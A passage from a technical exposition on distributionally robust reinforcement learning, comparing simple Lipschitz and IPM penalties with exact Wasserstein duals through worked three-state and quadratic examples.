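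*Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs* (Husain, 2020) proves the identity for any class of bounded measurable test functions on a compact space. Its supplement works with finitely additive measures, where the set of laws is compact even if the test functions are discontinuous. For $W_1$ the space needn't be compact. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) restates a dual that holds on any complete separable metric space when $V$ is measurable and bounded above. The dual also covers $W_p$ for $p>1$, the case that *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang and Blanchet, 2026) applies to control problems.

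Husain maximises losses. In terms of rewards, his theorem states that the worst case lies below the nominal expectation by exactly

$$\min_{g\le V}\Big\{\mathbb E_p[V-g]+\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(g)\Big\},$$

the cost of cutting $V$ down to $g$ plus the penalty on what remains. One of his examples, with the sign reversed, takes $V(t)=t+\sin 2t$ on the real line, a normal nominal law centred at 0, and a $W_1$ ball of radius 1. The Lipschitz constant of $V$ is 3, so the simple penalty is 3. The straight line $g(t)=t-1$ lies below $V$ and has Lipschitz constant 1. The cut costs 1 on average and the remaining penalty is 1, so the expectation can fall by at most 2. The real line is not compact, but this bound needs only the easy half of the duality.

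The constant $g=\min V$ is also a minorant of $V$, and its gauge is zero. The expectation therefore falls by at most the smaller of $\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(V)$ and $\mathbb E_pV-\min V$. Husain shows that the exact penalty is the largest subadditive function below the smaller of these two bounds, where subadditive means that the penalty on a sum is at most the sum of the penalties.

### The three-state example

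The states are again 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with $V=(0,1,3)$ and $p=(0.2,0.5,0.3)$. The nominal expectation is 1.4 and the Lipschitz constant of $V$ is 2, so the simple formula for $W_1$ gives $1.4-2\delta$.

At $\delta=0.2$ the adversary moves 0.2 of probability from state 2 to state 1. Each unit of mass moved loses 2 in value, so the expectation falls to 1.0, which matches the formula. At $\delta=0.5$ state 2 has only 0.3 of probability to move, so the adversary moves all of it to state 1 and uses the remaining 0.2 of the radius to move mass from state 1 to state 0, which loses only 1 per unit. The worst case is $1.4-0.6-0.2=0.6$, but the formula gives 0.4.

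The dual confirms both numbers. For each cap $\lambda$ on the Lipschitz constant, there is a single largest minorant of $V$, so the search over functions reduces to a search over $\lambda$. For $\lambda$ between 1 and 2 this minorant is $(0,1,1+\lambda)$, and the dual objective is

$$0.8+0.3\lambda-\delta\lambda.$$

Between $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=2$, each unit of slope adds 0.3 to the expectation, because state 2 has probability 0.3, and adds $\delta$ to the penalty. At $\delta=0.2$ the expectation rises faster than the penalty, so the best choice is $\lambda=2$, or $g=V$. At $\delta=0.5$ the penalty rises faster, so the best choice is $\lambda=1$, or $g=(0,1,2)$, with objective $1.1-0.5=0.6$. Reducing $\lambda$ below 1 lowers the objective, since the largest minorant is then $(0,\lambda,2\lambda)$ and the expectation falls by 1.1 per unit of slope while the penalty falls by only 0.5.

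The worst-case expectation is $1.4-2\delta$ for $\delta\le 0.3$, $1.1-\delta$ for $0.3\le\delta\le 1.1$, and 0 for larger $\delta$, where all the probability is on state 0. The simple formula, which is $1.4-2\delta$ at every radius, is negative beyond $\delta=0.7$. No law can give a negative expectation, because $V$ is never negative.

For total variation the gauge is the range, 3, and the adversary moves probability from the best state to the worst. At $\delta=0.2$ this lowers the expectation by 0.6, to 0.8, matching the formula. At $\delta=0.5$ the adversary moves all the probability from state 2, which lowers the expectation by 0.9, and then moves 0.2 from state 1, which lowers it by another 0.2. The worst case is 0.3, while the formula gives $-0.1$. The best minorant is now $V$ capped at 1, $g=(0,1,1)$, with expectation 0.8 and penalty 0.5. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated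 Credal Ambiguity Sets*, restate the general solution for losses. In terms of rewards, the adversary moves the best-valued share $\delta$ of the nominal probability to the worst state.

For maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with the kernel $2^{-|i-j|}$, the gauge is about 2.53. The adversary's best change to $p$ is $\delta$ times $(0.63,0.32,-0.95)$, which reduces the probability of state 2 to zero when the radius $\delta$ reaches about 0.32. At $\delta=0.5$, the worst-case distribution is about $(0.68,0.32,0)$.

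| Distance | Formula exact up to | Worst case, $\delta=0.2$ | Formula, $\delta=0.2$ | Worst case, $\delta=0.5$ | Formula, $\delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | 0.30 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| MMD | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

### When the simple penalty is exact

In all three cases the formula fails once state 2 has no probability left to move. For $W_1$ at $\delta=0.5$, the formula's answer corresponds to moving 0.5 from state 2 to state 1, which gives the vector $(0.2,1.0,-0.2)$. Its entries sum to one and the expectation of $V$ under it is exactly 0.4, but it isn't a probability distribution because its last entry is negative.

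If the adversary may use negative masses, the simple penalty always gives the exact worst case. In the Lagrangian, $q$ then only has to sum to one, so whenever $V-g$ takes two different values, the adversary can make $\mathbb E_q[V-g]$ arbitrarily low by putting a large positive mass on the lower value and a large negative mass on the higher one. This leaves $g=V$, up to a constant, as the only useful choice. But with negative masses the backup is no longer monotone. Under $(0.2,1.0,-0.2)$, for example, a higher value in state 2 lowers the expectation.

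The same distinction applies when a modeller describes uncertainty as an additive error in the transition kernel, using a set of the form $P_0+\mathcal P$. For such sets, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) characterises the robust value function by constraints that subtract the support function of $\mathcal P$, which is the largest inner product of a given vector with a member of $\mathcal P$. If $\mathcal P$ is a full norm ball, the support function is the radius times a dual norm, which is a penalty of the simple kind. The support function may be smaller if $\mathcal P$ contains only errors that keep every probability non-negative.

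For true probability laws, the nominal law must have enough mass in the right places. With $W_1$ the condition is easy to state. A transport plan lowers the expectation by the full $\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(V)$ only if it spends the whole radius and moves mass solely between pairs of states where $V$ drops at the maximum slope. Let $D(x)$ be the greatest distance that mass can travel from $x$ while $V$ drops at this slope overall, or zero if there is no such move. On a finite state space the simple penalty is exact if and only if

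$$\sum_xp(x)\,D(x)\ \ge\ \delta.$$

In the example, only the step from 2 to 1 has slope 2, so $D=(0,0,1)$ and the sum is 0.3. The move from 2 to 0 doesn't count because its average slope is only 1.5.

If all the nominal mass is on state 0, where $V$ is lowest, no law can lower the expectation. The true worst case is therefore 0 at every radius, but the formula gives $-2\delta$ for $W_1$. With all mass on state 2, the worst case for radii up to 1 is $3-2\delta$, and the formula is exact. With all mass on state 1, the worst case over the same radii is $1-\delta$, but the formula gives $1-2\delta$. The drop between states 2 and 1 sets the Lipschitz constant for the whole line, and the simple penalty applies that constant even when the nominal process is nowhere near the drop. Point masses are ordinary nominal laws, since deterministic simulators always produce them.

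If there are finitely many states and the nominal law $p$ gives each of them positive probability, the simple penalty is exact for every small enough radius $\delta$. This holds for any integral probability metric (IPM) under which $V$ has a finite gauge, because the worst signed change to $p$ grows in proportion to $\delta$, and a small enough change cannot make a positive probability negative. But the largest such radius can be tiny. For total variation, it equals the nominal probability of the states where $V$ is highest. If the nominal law is uniform over 10,000 states whose values all differ, the penalty is exact only up to $\delta=0.0001$.

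On a continuum the penalty can be inexact at every positive radius and still be close. Let the next state be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with $V(x)=x^2$. The slope reaches its maximum, 2, only at the right-hand end, so no move of positive length has slope 2. The best the adversary can do is to collect all the mass above a threshold at that threshold, which lowers the expectation by

$$2\delta-\tfrac23(2\delta)^{3/2}$$

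for radii up to 1/2. At $\delta=0.02$ the simple penalty of $2\delta$ overstates the fall by about 15%, and at $\delta=0.0002$ by 1.4%.

Husain gives a necessary and sufficient condition for any test class. In terms of losses, the simple penalty is exact for a function $h$ if and only if, for some law $\mu$, $h$ minimises

$$\mathbb E_p\hat h-\mathbb E_\mu\hat h+\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(\hat h)$$

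over all functions $\hat h$. (His own gauge does not allow for an additive constant.) He interprets this as a classifier trained to tell $p$ from $\mu$ with a penalty on its complexity. The condition has a simpler reading. Doubling $\hat h$ doubles the objective, so its minimum is either zero or minus infinity, and it is zero exactly when $\mu$ lies in the ball. For $h$ to reach zero, its expectation must differ between $\mu$ and $p$ by the full penalty. So the simple penalty is exact when some genuine probability law in the ball attains the weak bound. The theorem doesn't remove the need to find that law, but it does show that nothing else is required.

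His framework also covers test classes that depend on a reference law $\mu$, such as all functions with $\mathbb E_\mu f^2\le1$. Subtracting the best constant then turns the gauge into the standard deviation of $V$ under $\mu$. If the modeller chooses $\mu=p$, the gauge in the three-state example is about 1.11. The worst signed change multiplies each probability $p(s)$ by

$$1-\delta\,\frac{V(s)-\mathbb E_pV}{\sigma_p(V)},$$

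where $\sigma_p(V)$ is the standard deviation. All these factors are non-negative up to $\delta\approx0.70$, so the penalty is exact up to there. Here the limit depends on how far the best value lies above the mean, measured in standard deviations, and a rare best state matters only through that ratio.

### The equality from static learning problems

Many readers will know the simple penalty as an exact result. In machine learning, a static problem is one with a single decision and no Bellman recursion, such as fitting a classifier to a data set. Regularisation adds a penalty on the classifier's weights to its average loss, to keep it from fitting accidents of the data. For a large family of losses $\ell$, this penalty equals the cost of robustness exactly:

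$$\sup_{W_1(q,p)\le\delta}\mathbb E_q\ell=\mathbb E_p\ell+\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell).$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* credits the discovery to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn in 2018. With $V=-\ell$, the equation is the simple penalty with equality.

Logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of inputs, is a standard case. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, show that its worst-case loss over a $W_1$ ball equals the average loss plus $\delta$ times a norm of the weights when the adversary can change the inputs but not the labels. They note that the equality fails if the labels can change too.

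*Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes how the adversary reaches the full penalty by moving a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability by a distance $\delta/\varepsilon$ and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. With $\delta=0.5$ and a Lipschitz constant of 2, the penalty is 1. Moving 1% of the probability by 50 units raises the expected loss by $0.01\times50\times2=1$ if the loss climbs at its full slope all the way. If the loss climbs more slowly at first, the shortfall matters less as the distance grows, so the starting point is irrelevant in the limit. The static result therefore needs no condition on the nominal law.

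The strategy needs unlimited space and a loss that keeps growing at its maximum rate. These conditions seldom both hold for value functions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $V$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so moving 1% of the probability lowers the expectation by at most 1% of that range, however far it moves. With a range of 10 in the example above, the expectation would fall by at most 0.1 instead of 1. Moving a little probability a long way is then the adversary's worst option, and the penalty again depends on how much probability lies where $V$ is steep.

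Most proofs of the static equality also assume a convex loss, which corresponds to a concave value function. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, measure what happens without this assumption. Let $\hat V$ be the smallest concave function that lies above $V$ everywhere. In terms of rewards, their theorem states that the true worst case exceeds the simple formula by at most

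$$\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(V)-\Big[\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(\hat V)-\mathbb E_p[\hat V-V]\Big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is the larger of $x$ and zero. If $V$ is concave, then $\hat V=V$ and the excess is zero. To show that the bound can be tight, they put all the nominal mass on the point where the loss is highest, which is the construction of the state-0 example.

The theorem requires the state space to be a whole vector space. On such a space, the bound is uninformative when $V$ is bounded, because a concave function that is bounded below must be constant. $\hat V$ is then constant, so its Lipschitz constant is zero and the bracket vanishes. The bound reduces to $\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(V)$, the full penalty, so it doesn't rule out that the entire penalty is excess. The theorem doesn't apply on a bounded state space, where even a linear value function can break the equality. For example, if $V(x)=x$ on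 $[0,1]$ and all nominal mass is at 0, the worst case is 0 but the formula gives $-\delta$.

The Bellman backup also tends to produce the wrong curvature, because it takes a maximum over actions, and the maximum of two smooth functions usually has a convex kink where the best action changes. The values $(0,1,3)$ are convex too. Concave value functions arise in some control problems, for example when the dynamics are linear and the reward is jointly concave in state and action. An inventory problem can satisfy the premises of the static theorem when the stock level may fall without limit and the backlog cost is proportional to the shortage.

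Of the two premises, an unbounded space matters more than convexity. Gao and colleagues drop convexity for losses that depend on a weighted sum of the inputs, provided that the loss reaches its steepest slope far from the origin. In their examples, it only needs to do so on one side. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) extends the sufficient conditions to more losses, including some that are not globally Lipschitz, and its proofs do not use strong duality. In their 2021 version, Cranko and colleagues list the premises of earlier results, all of which assume a Euclidean space $\mathbb R^d$ and an empirical nominal distribution.

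A similar one-sided result holds in reinforcement learning. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts a Wasserstein ball around a distribution over whole transition models, so the adversary moves probability between models instead of between next states. The value of a fixed policy is a function of the model and generally isn't convex. The proof replaces this function with its largest closed convex minorant and shows that the regularised value is a lower bound on the robust value.

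The gap can still be small in practice. Cranko and colleagues generated 100 random classifiers, each a weighted sum of 100 Gaussian bumps centred on images of handwritten digits. They compared the Lipschitz-penalised loss with the loss under small adversarial changes to the images. The two were close for nearly all the classifiers, although the functions were not convex. The bumps were as wide as the median distance between images, so the experiment covers smooth functions under small perturbations. It gives little evidence about a value function with a sharp drop that most transitions never approach.

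### Value functions outside a kernel space

For MMD, the simple penalty also requires $V$ minus some constant to belong to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), since otherwise the gauge is infinite. Husain therefore states his kernel bound only for functions in the RKHS. For these functions, subtracting the best constant first can tighten the bound. In the three-state example, it lowers the penalty at $\delta=0.2$ from 0.62 to 0.51.

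If $V$ lies outside the space, its gauge is infinite and the weak bound is uninformative, because its lower bound on the worst case is minus infinity. On an interval, the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel contains only infinitely differentiable functions, so even one kink where the best action changes excludes $V$. The RKHS of the kernel $2^{-|x-y|}$ includes functions with kinks but none with jumps.

Replacing the continuum with a grid makes the gauge finite, but it still grows as the grid gets finer. If $V$ jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle of the unit interval and the kernel is $2^{-|x-y|}$, the gauge is about 8.5 with a grid spacing of 0.01 and about 85 with a spacing of 0.0001. A jump also makes the Lipschitz constant infinite, so the simple $W_1$ penalty fails in the same way.

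The exact dual still works, because only the minorant $g$ must belong to the space. Take again the linear functions of the position $i$, now with slope at most 1 in absolute value, for which $V=(0,1,3)$ has an infinite gauge. At radius zero the best linear minorant is $g=(-1,1,3)$, whose expectation is 1.2. This is the exact worst case, because the law $(0,0.9,0.1)$ has the same mean position as $p$ and attains 1.2. At $\delta=0.2$ the minorant $g=(0,1,2)$ gives $1.1-0.2=0.9$, and the law $(0.1,0.9,0)$ attains this value.

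The search is harder for a general kernel than for $W_1$ because there is usually no largest minorant under a given cap on the norm, so it can't be reduced to a search over a single number. *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) develops a duality theory for kernel-based uncertainty sets. Requiring $g\le V$ in every state imposes infinitely many constraints, which the paper discretises to get a finite convex program. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) uses a theorem from that work to write the unknown function as a weighted sum of kernel functions, some centred on the data and the rest on additional points. If a program checks the inequality only at chosen points, $g$ may exceed $V$ between them, and the result is then no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

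A cheaper repair starts from any fitted function $\hat g$ in the space. If $\hat g$ differs from $V$ by at most $e$ in every state, then $\hat g-e$ is a minorant with the same gauge, and

$$\inf_{d_{\mathcal F}(q,p)\le\delta}\mathbb E_qV\ \ge\ \mathbb E_p\hat g-e-\delta\,\rho_{\mathcal F}(\hat g).$$

The same correction applies to the linear features of Zhou and colleagues, where the penalty is the radius times the norm of the weight vector, excluding the bias. The correction requires a bound on the fitting error in every state the adversary can reach, including states that never appear in samples from the nominal law.

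## The Wasserstein backup: inf-convolution and local slopes

For a $W_1$ ball, finding the best minorant reduced to a search over one number, the cap $\lambda$ on its slope. A similar reduction works for every Wasserstein distance $W_p$, even though those with $p>1$ are not IPMs and so have no gauge, and it gives the exact worst case at every radius. For $p>1$ and a small radius, it also yields a different penalty, which depends on how steep $V$ is at the next states that are likely under the nominal law. In this section, $p$ is always the exponent of the distance, and $P_0$ is the nominal law of the next state after one fixed state and action.

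### A price for transport

The inf-convolution of $V$ at price $\lambda\ge0$ is the function

$$V^\lambda(z)=\inf_y\big\{V(y)+\lambda\,d(z,y)^p\big\},$$

and the worst case over a $W_p$ ball is

$$\inf_{W_p(q,P_0)\le\delta}\mathbb E_qV\ =\ \sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E_{P_0}V^\lambda-\lambda\delta^p\Big\}.$$

Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, credit this duality to Blanchet and Murthy and to Gao and Kleywegt.

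The number $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of transport. Moving a mass $m$ from $z$ to $y$ uses $m\,d(z,y)^p$ units, and the ball limits the total to $\delta^p$, so transport used for one move leaves less for the others. Replacing this limit with the penalty lets the adversary choose each move separately. From each nominal next state $z$, it picks the destination $y$ with the lowest sum of value and penalty, and that sum is $V^\lambda(z)$. Subtracting $\lambda\delta^p$ offsets the penalty on the $\delta^p$ units of transport that the ball allows.

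One half of the theorem takes a single line. Let a plan carry $X$, with law $P_0$, to $Y$, with law $q$, at a total cost of at most $\delta^p$. Then, for every $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb E\,V(Y)=\mathbb E\big[V(Y)+\lambda\,d(X,Y)^p\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E\,d(X,Y)^p\ \ge\ \mathbb E\,V^\lambda(X)-\lambda\delta^p.$$

The other half is that the bound is tight for some $\lambda$. With finitely many states, this is ordinary linear programming duality. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) writes the adversary's problem as a linear program whose unknowns are the masses carried from each state to each other state. The masses leaving a state must add up to its nominal probability, and the total transport cost must not exceed $\delta^p$. $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the cost constraint.

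On general spaces, Wang and Blanchet state the duality for a non-negative, lower semicontinuous $V$ with a finite nominal expectation. Adding a constant makes any $V$ that is bounded below non-negative. If $V$ has no lower bound, it must not fall faster than the $p$-th power of distance, since otherwise the worst-case expectation is $-\infty$, as Gao and colleagues remark for losses. For example, with $V(y)=-y^2$ and a $W_1$ ball, the adversary can move a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability by $\delta/\varepsilon$, as in the static problems. This lowers the expectation by roughly $\delta^2/\varepsilon$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Control problems with quadratic costs on an unbounded space therefore need $p\ge2$.

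With the dual in place, the robust backup becomes

$$(TV)(s)=\max_a\ \sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)}V^\lambda-\gamma\lambda\delta^p\Big].$$

The dual form replaces the infimum over laws with a search over a single number, $\lambda$, and, inside $V^\lambda$, a search over next states. A program can optimise over the action and $\lambda$ together, since both are maximisations.

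The optimal $\lambda$ is easy to find by bisection. The objective is concave in $\lambda$, and Hafsi and colleagues show that, when the minimisers are unique, its slope equals the transport the adversary uses at that $\lambda$ minus $\delta^p$. If the transport exceeds $\delta^p$, then $\lambda$ is too small. The objective equals $\inf V$ at $\lambda=0$ and is at most $\mathbb E_{P_0}V-\lambda\delta^p$ at any $\lambda$, so no $\lambda$ above $(\mathbb E_{P_0}V-\inf V)/\delta^p$ can be optimal.

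In the three-state example, with $V=(0,1,3)$ and nominal law $(0.2,0.5,0.3)$, the squared distance used by $W_2$ is 1 for a one-step move and 4 for a two-step move. For multipliers $\lambda$ between 1 and 2, $V^\lambda=(0,1,1+\lambda)$, and the dual objective is $0.8+0.3\lambda-\lambda\delta^2$. The best multiplier is $\lambda=2$ at both $\delta=0.2$ and $\delta=0.5$, and the worst-case values are 1.32 and 0.9, respectively. The $W_1$ balls of the same radii gave lower values, 1.0 and 0.6, because those balls are larger.

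When the multiplier is 2, mass in state 2 gives the same value whether it stays, for 3, or moves to state 1, for 1 plus a transport penalty of 2. The adversary can therefore move just enough of this mass to use its budget exactly and leave the rest. It never needs to split the mass at more than one state. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (Yang, 2018) restates this result for $N$ equally likely samples. If a worst-case law exists, there is one supported on at most $N+1$ points, in which each sample's mass goes to a single point, except possibly for one sample whose mass is split between two.

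### The adversary's moves for three exponents

For $p=1$, the inf-convolution $V^\lambda$ is the largest function below $V$ with Lipschitz constant at most $\lambda$. It lies below $V$ because the infimum includes $y=z$, and the triangle inequality bounds its Lipschitz constant by $\lambda$. It is the largest because any other such function $g$ satisfies $g(z)\le g(y)+\lambda d(z,y)\le V(y)+\lambda d(z,y)$ for every $y$, and taking the infimum over $y$ gives $g\le V^\lambda$. The dual is therefore the minorant formula of the previous section, using only the largest minorant for each $\lambda$.

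For $p=2$ and Euclidean distance, $V^\lambda$ is the Moreau envelope of $V$, a standard smoothing device in convex optimisation. Let $V(y)=y^2$ on the real line, and let the nominal law have second moment $\mathbb E_{P_0}X^2=1$, so that the nominal expectation of $V$ is 1. From $z$, the adversary minimises $y^2+\lambda(z-y)^2$. The best destination is $y=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}z$, which gives

$$V^\lambda(z)=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,z^2.$$

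The dual objective is $\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}-\lambda\delta^2$. For any radius $\delta$ up to 1, it reaches its maximum, $(1-\delta)^2$, at $\lambda=1/\delta-1$. With $\delta=0.1$, the optimal $\lambda$ is 9 and the worst-case value is 0.81. The adversary moves every next state a tenth of the way to zero, so the mean squared displacement is $\mathbb E(0.1X)^2=0.01$, the most the radius allows. A Lipschitz penalty would be useless here because $y^2$ has no finite Lipschitz constant on the real line.

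As the radius $\delta$ grows, the worst-case value changes at the rate $-p\lambda\delta^{p-1}$, where $\lambda$ is the optimal multiplier. In this example the rate is $-2\times9\times0.1=-1.8$, which matches the derivative of $(1-\delta)^2$ at $\delta=0.1$.

For $p=\infty$, the distance between two laws is the smallest $r$ for which some plan moves (almost) no mass farther than $r$. There is no shared budget and so no price to find. Gao and colleagues give the formula for losses and a nominal law made of samples. In terms of rewards it reads

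$$\inf_{W_\infty(q,P_0)\le\delta}\mathbb E_qV=\mathbb E_{P_0}\Big[\inf_{d(y,X)\le\delta}V(y)\Big].$$

The adversary moves each next state to the lowest value within distance $\delta$ of it.

The table compares the three exponents for $V(y)=y^2$, $\delta=0.1$ and a standard normal nominal law, whose second moment is 1. The last column gives the small-radius formula derived in the next part.

| Exponent | What the adversary does | Worst case | Small-radius formula |
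|---|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | pulls every state beyond $\pm1.26$ back to $\pm1.26$ | 0.665 | no finite value |
| $p=2$ | moves every state 10% of the way to 0 | 0.810 | 0.800 |
| $p=\infty$ | moves every state up to 0.1 towards 0 | 0.850 | 0.840 |

Under $W_1$, the adversary uses its whole transport budget on the 21% of the probability mass in the value function's steep tails. Under $W_\infty$, it cannot concentrate the budget, and the expected value falls least.

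### A penalty on local slopes

Suppose $V$ is differentiable on $\mathbb R^d$, and the adversary moves a next state $x$ downhill by a small distance $t(x)$. The value there falls by about $\|\nabla V(x)\|_*\,t(x)$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures distance (for Euclidean distance, it is the ordinary length of the gradient). The ball requires $\mathbb E_{P_0}t^p\le\delta^p$. By Hölder's inequality, the average fall is then at most

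$$\Big(\mathbb E_{P_0}\|\nabla V\|_*^q\Big)^{1/q}\Big(\mathbb E_{P_0}t^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

with equality when $t^p$ is proportional to $\|\nabla V\|_*^q$. For small radii this gives

$$\inf_{W_p(q',P_0)\le\delta}\mathbb E_{q'}V=\mathbb E_{P_0}V-\delta\Big(\mathbb E_{P_0}\|\nabla V\|_*^q\Big)^{1/q}+o(\delta),$$

where $q'$ is the adversary's law and $o(\delta)$ is an error that vanishes faster than $\delta$.

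The penalty is the radius times an average slope of $V$ under the nominal law. For $p=2$, the average is the root mean square, and the adversary moves each state in proportion to the slope there. For $p=\infty$, the average is the plain mean, and the adversary moves every state equally far. In the example $V(y)=y^2$ under $W_2$, the slope at $y$ is $2|y|$, and its root mean square is 2. The formula therefore gives $1-0.2=0.80$, while the exact value is 0.81.

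Gao and colleagues prove the expansion for nominal distributions made of samples, and Hafsi and colleagues credit Bartl and coauthors with the general study of how Wasserstein worst cases change with the radius. Gao and colleagues also show that if the gradient of $V$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and $p\ge2$, the formula is off by at most $L\delta^2$. For $y^2$, $L$ is 2, so the exact value must lie between 0.78 and 0.82. Gao and colleagues note that deep learning researchers had already used gradient penalties as a heuristic. Such penalties also appear in some trained agents.

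The local penalty, unlike a Lipschitz penalty, depends on where each action leads. Suppose $V(y)=y^2$ as before, but the states are limited to $[-1,1]$, where the Lipschitz constant is 2. One action always leads to $y=1$ and another to $y=0.2$. With $\delta=0.1$, the Lipschitz penalty is 0.2 for both actions. The local penalty is 0.2 for the first and 0.04 for the second, and the exact decreases in value are 0.19 and 0.03.

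Fonseca and Junca list four conditions for the expansion: the space is convex, the gradient is Lipschitz, $V$ falls no faster than the $p$-th power of distance over long moves, and certain moments of the gradient are finite. Value functions can violate most of these. Convexity of the space is not enough by itself, because the nominal next state may lie at a boundary where $V$ cannot fall further, as in the earlier example of $V(x)=x$ on $[0,1]$ with all the mass at 0. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by working on the whole of $\mathbb R^d$. At a boundary the formula overstates the fall in value, so its error is conservative.

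At a peak of $V$ the error goes the other way, and the first-order penalty is too small. Let $V(y)=-y^2$ and suppose the next state is 0 with certainty. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the first-order penalty is also zero, but a $W_2$ adversary can lower the expectation by $\delta^2$. This error is small and within the bound, but good policies steer towards peaks of $V$, so the penalty tends to vanish near the states they often visit. A designer who relies on it should also check the curvature there.

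When $p>1$, a grid with spacing $h$ larger than $\delta$ makes the penalty too small. The adversary cannot move mass a short distance, so it has to move a small fraction of the mass by a whole step, which lowers the expected value less for the same radius. If $V$ has the same slope everywhere, the penalty on the grid is the continuum penalty times $(\delta/h)^{p-1}$. With a spacing of 0.1 and a radius of 0.01, a $W_2$ backup applies only a tenth of the intended penalty, and a $W_\infty$ backup applies none. For the same reason, the $W_2$ worst case in the three-state example is $1.4-2\delta^2$ for small $\delta$, with no linear term. For $p=1$ the factor is 1, so the grid does not reduce the penalty.

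The exponent $p=1$ has its own difficulty, because under $W_1$ a long move can be as efficient as a short one. The first-order penalty is then $\delta$ times the steepest average slope from a nominal next state $x$ to any other state $y$,

$$\sup_{x,\,y}\ \frac{V(x)-V(y)}{d(x,y)},$$

where $x$ ranges over the support of $P_0$ and $y$ over all states. Fonseca and Junca use the largest gradient on the support instead, which can be too small. Let $V(y)=-\sqrt{1+y^2}$ and let the next state be surely 1. The slope there is about 0.71, so their formula gives a fall of $0.71\delta$. Farther out the slope approaches 1, and by sending a sliver of probability a very long way the adversary can bring the fall as close to $\delta$ as it likes. Gao and colleagues assume for $p=1$ that the samples come from a law with a density over the whole space, so a large enough sample includes points where the slope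 is nearly maximal.

For $p>1$, long moves do not matter at small radii. If a long move of distance $d$ lowers $V$ by at most $Cd^p$, then all the long moves allowed within radius $\delta$ lower the expectation by at most $C\delta^p$, which is negligible next to $\delta$. The penalty is therefore local for every $p>1$, but only partly local for $p=1$.

### The search over next states

The dual leaves one hard step, the minimisation over $y$ inside $V^\lambda$. With $n$ states, computing $V^\lambda$ by trying every $y$ takes about $n^2$ operations for each value of $\lambda$. If rewards do not depend on the next state, $V^\lambda$ is the same function for every state-action pair, so it can be computed once for each $\lambda$ and reused across the whole backup. The linear program would instead need $n^2$ unknowns for each state-action pair.

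On a continuum there are too many candidates to try. Yang rewrites the problem as a semi-infinite program, one with finitely many unknowns and infinitely many constraints. For samples $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and in terms of rewards, it maximises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i-\lambda\delta^p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_i\le\gamma V(y)+\lambda\,d(z_i,y)^p\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and } y,$$

and the robust backup adds the reward and maximises over actions too. The unknowns are $\lambda$ and the $N$ numbers $\ell_i$. Checking the constraints for one sample is the same minimisation over $y$ as before, so the rewriting organises the work without removing it.

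For a general $V$, such as a neural network, that minimisation is not convex and may have many local minima. Fonseca and Junca cite an example where the exact Wasserstein formulation is NP-hard, a multi-product newsvendor problem in which a shop orders several goods before it knows the demand. For static problems, they drop the worst case and instead penalise the gradient norm at a few chosen scenarios, such as a representative part of the data or a set of past crises.

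A larger multiplier $\lambda$ makes the minimization over $y$ easier. For $p=2$ and Euclidean distance, the objective $V(y)+\lambda\|y-z\|^2$ is convex in $y$ once $2\lambda$ exceeds $L$, the strongest downward curvature of $V$. At small radii the optimal $\lambda$ is close to $G/(2\delta)$, where $G$ is the root mean square slope of $V$ under $P_0$, so the objective is convex when $\delta$ is below roughly $G/L$. Taking a maximum over smooth action values creates convex kinks in $V$, which don't affect this condition, though they do invalidate the gradient expansion. At larger radii, or where $V$ is nearly flat under $P_0$, the optimal $\lambda$ falls and local minima can appear.

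A suboptimal $\lambda$ still gives a valid lower bound on the worst case, because weak duality holds for every $\lambda$. But if the search over $y$ stops at a local minimum that is not global, it overestimates $V^\lambda$, and the computed value may exceed the true worst case. A designer who wants a guarantee should therefore devote more computation to the search over $y$ and accept a rough $\lambda$.

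Sampling adds another optimistic error. The dual uses only expectations under $P_0$, so it can be estimated with samples from the nominal simulator. But Wang, Velasquez and colleagues observe in *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that plugging an estimated kernel into a robust backup gives a biased estimate, because the backup is not linear in the nominal law. Here the bias is upwards, since choosing the best dual multiplier for each set of samples gives a higher average than choosing one multiplier for the whole law.

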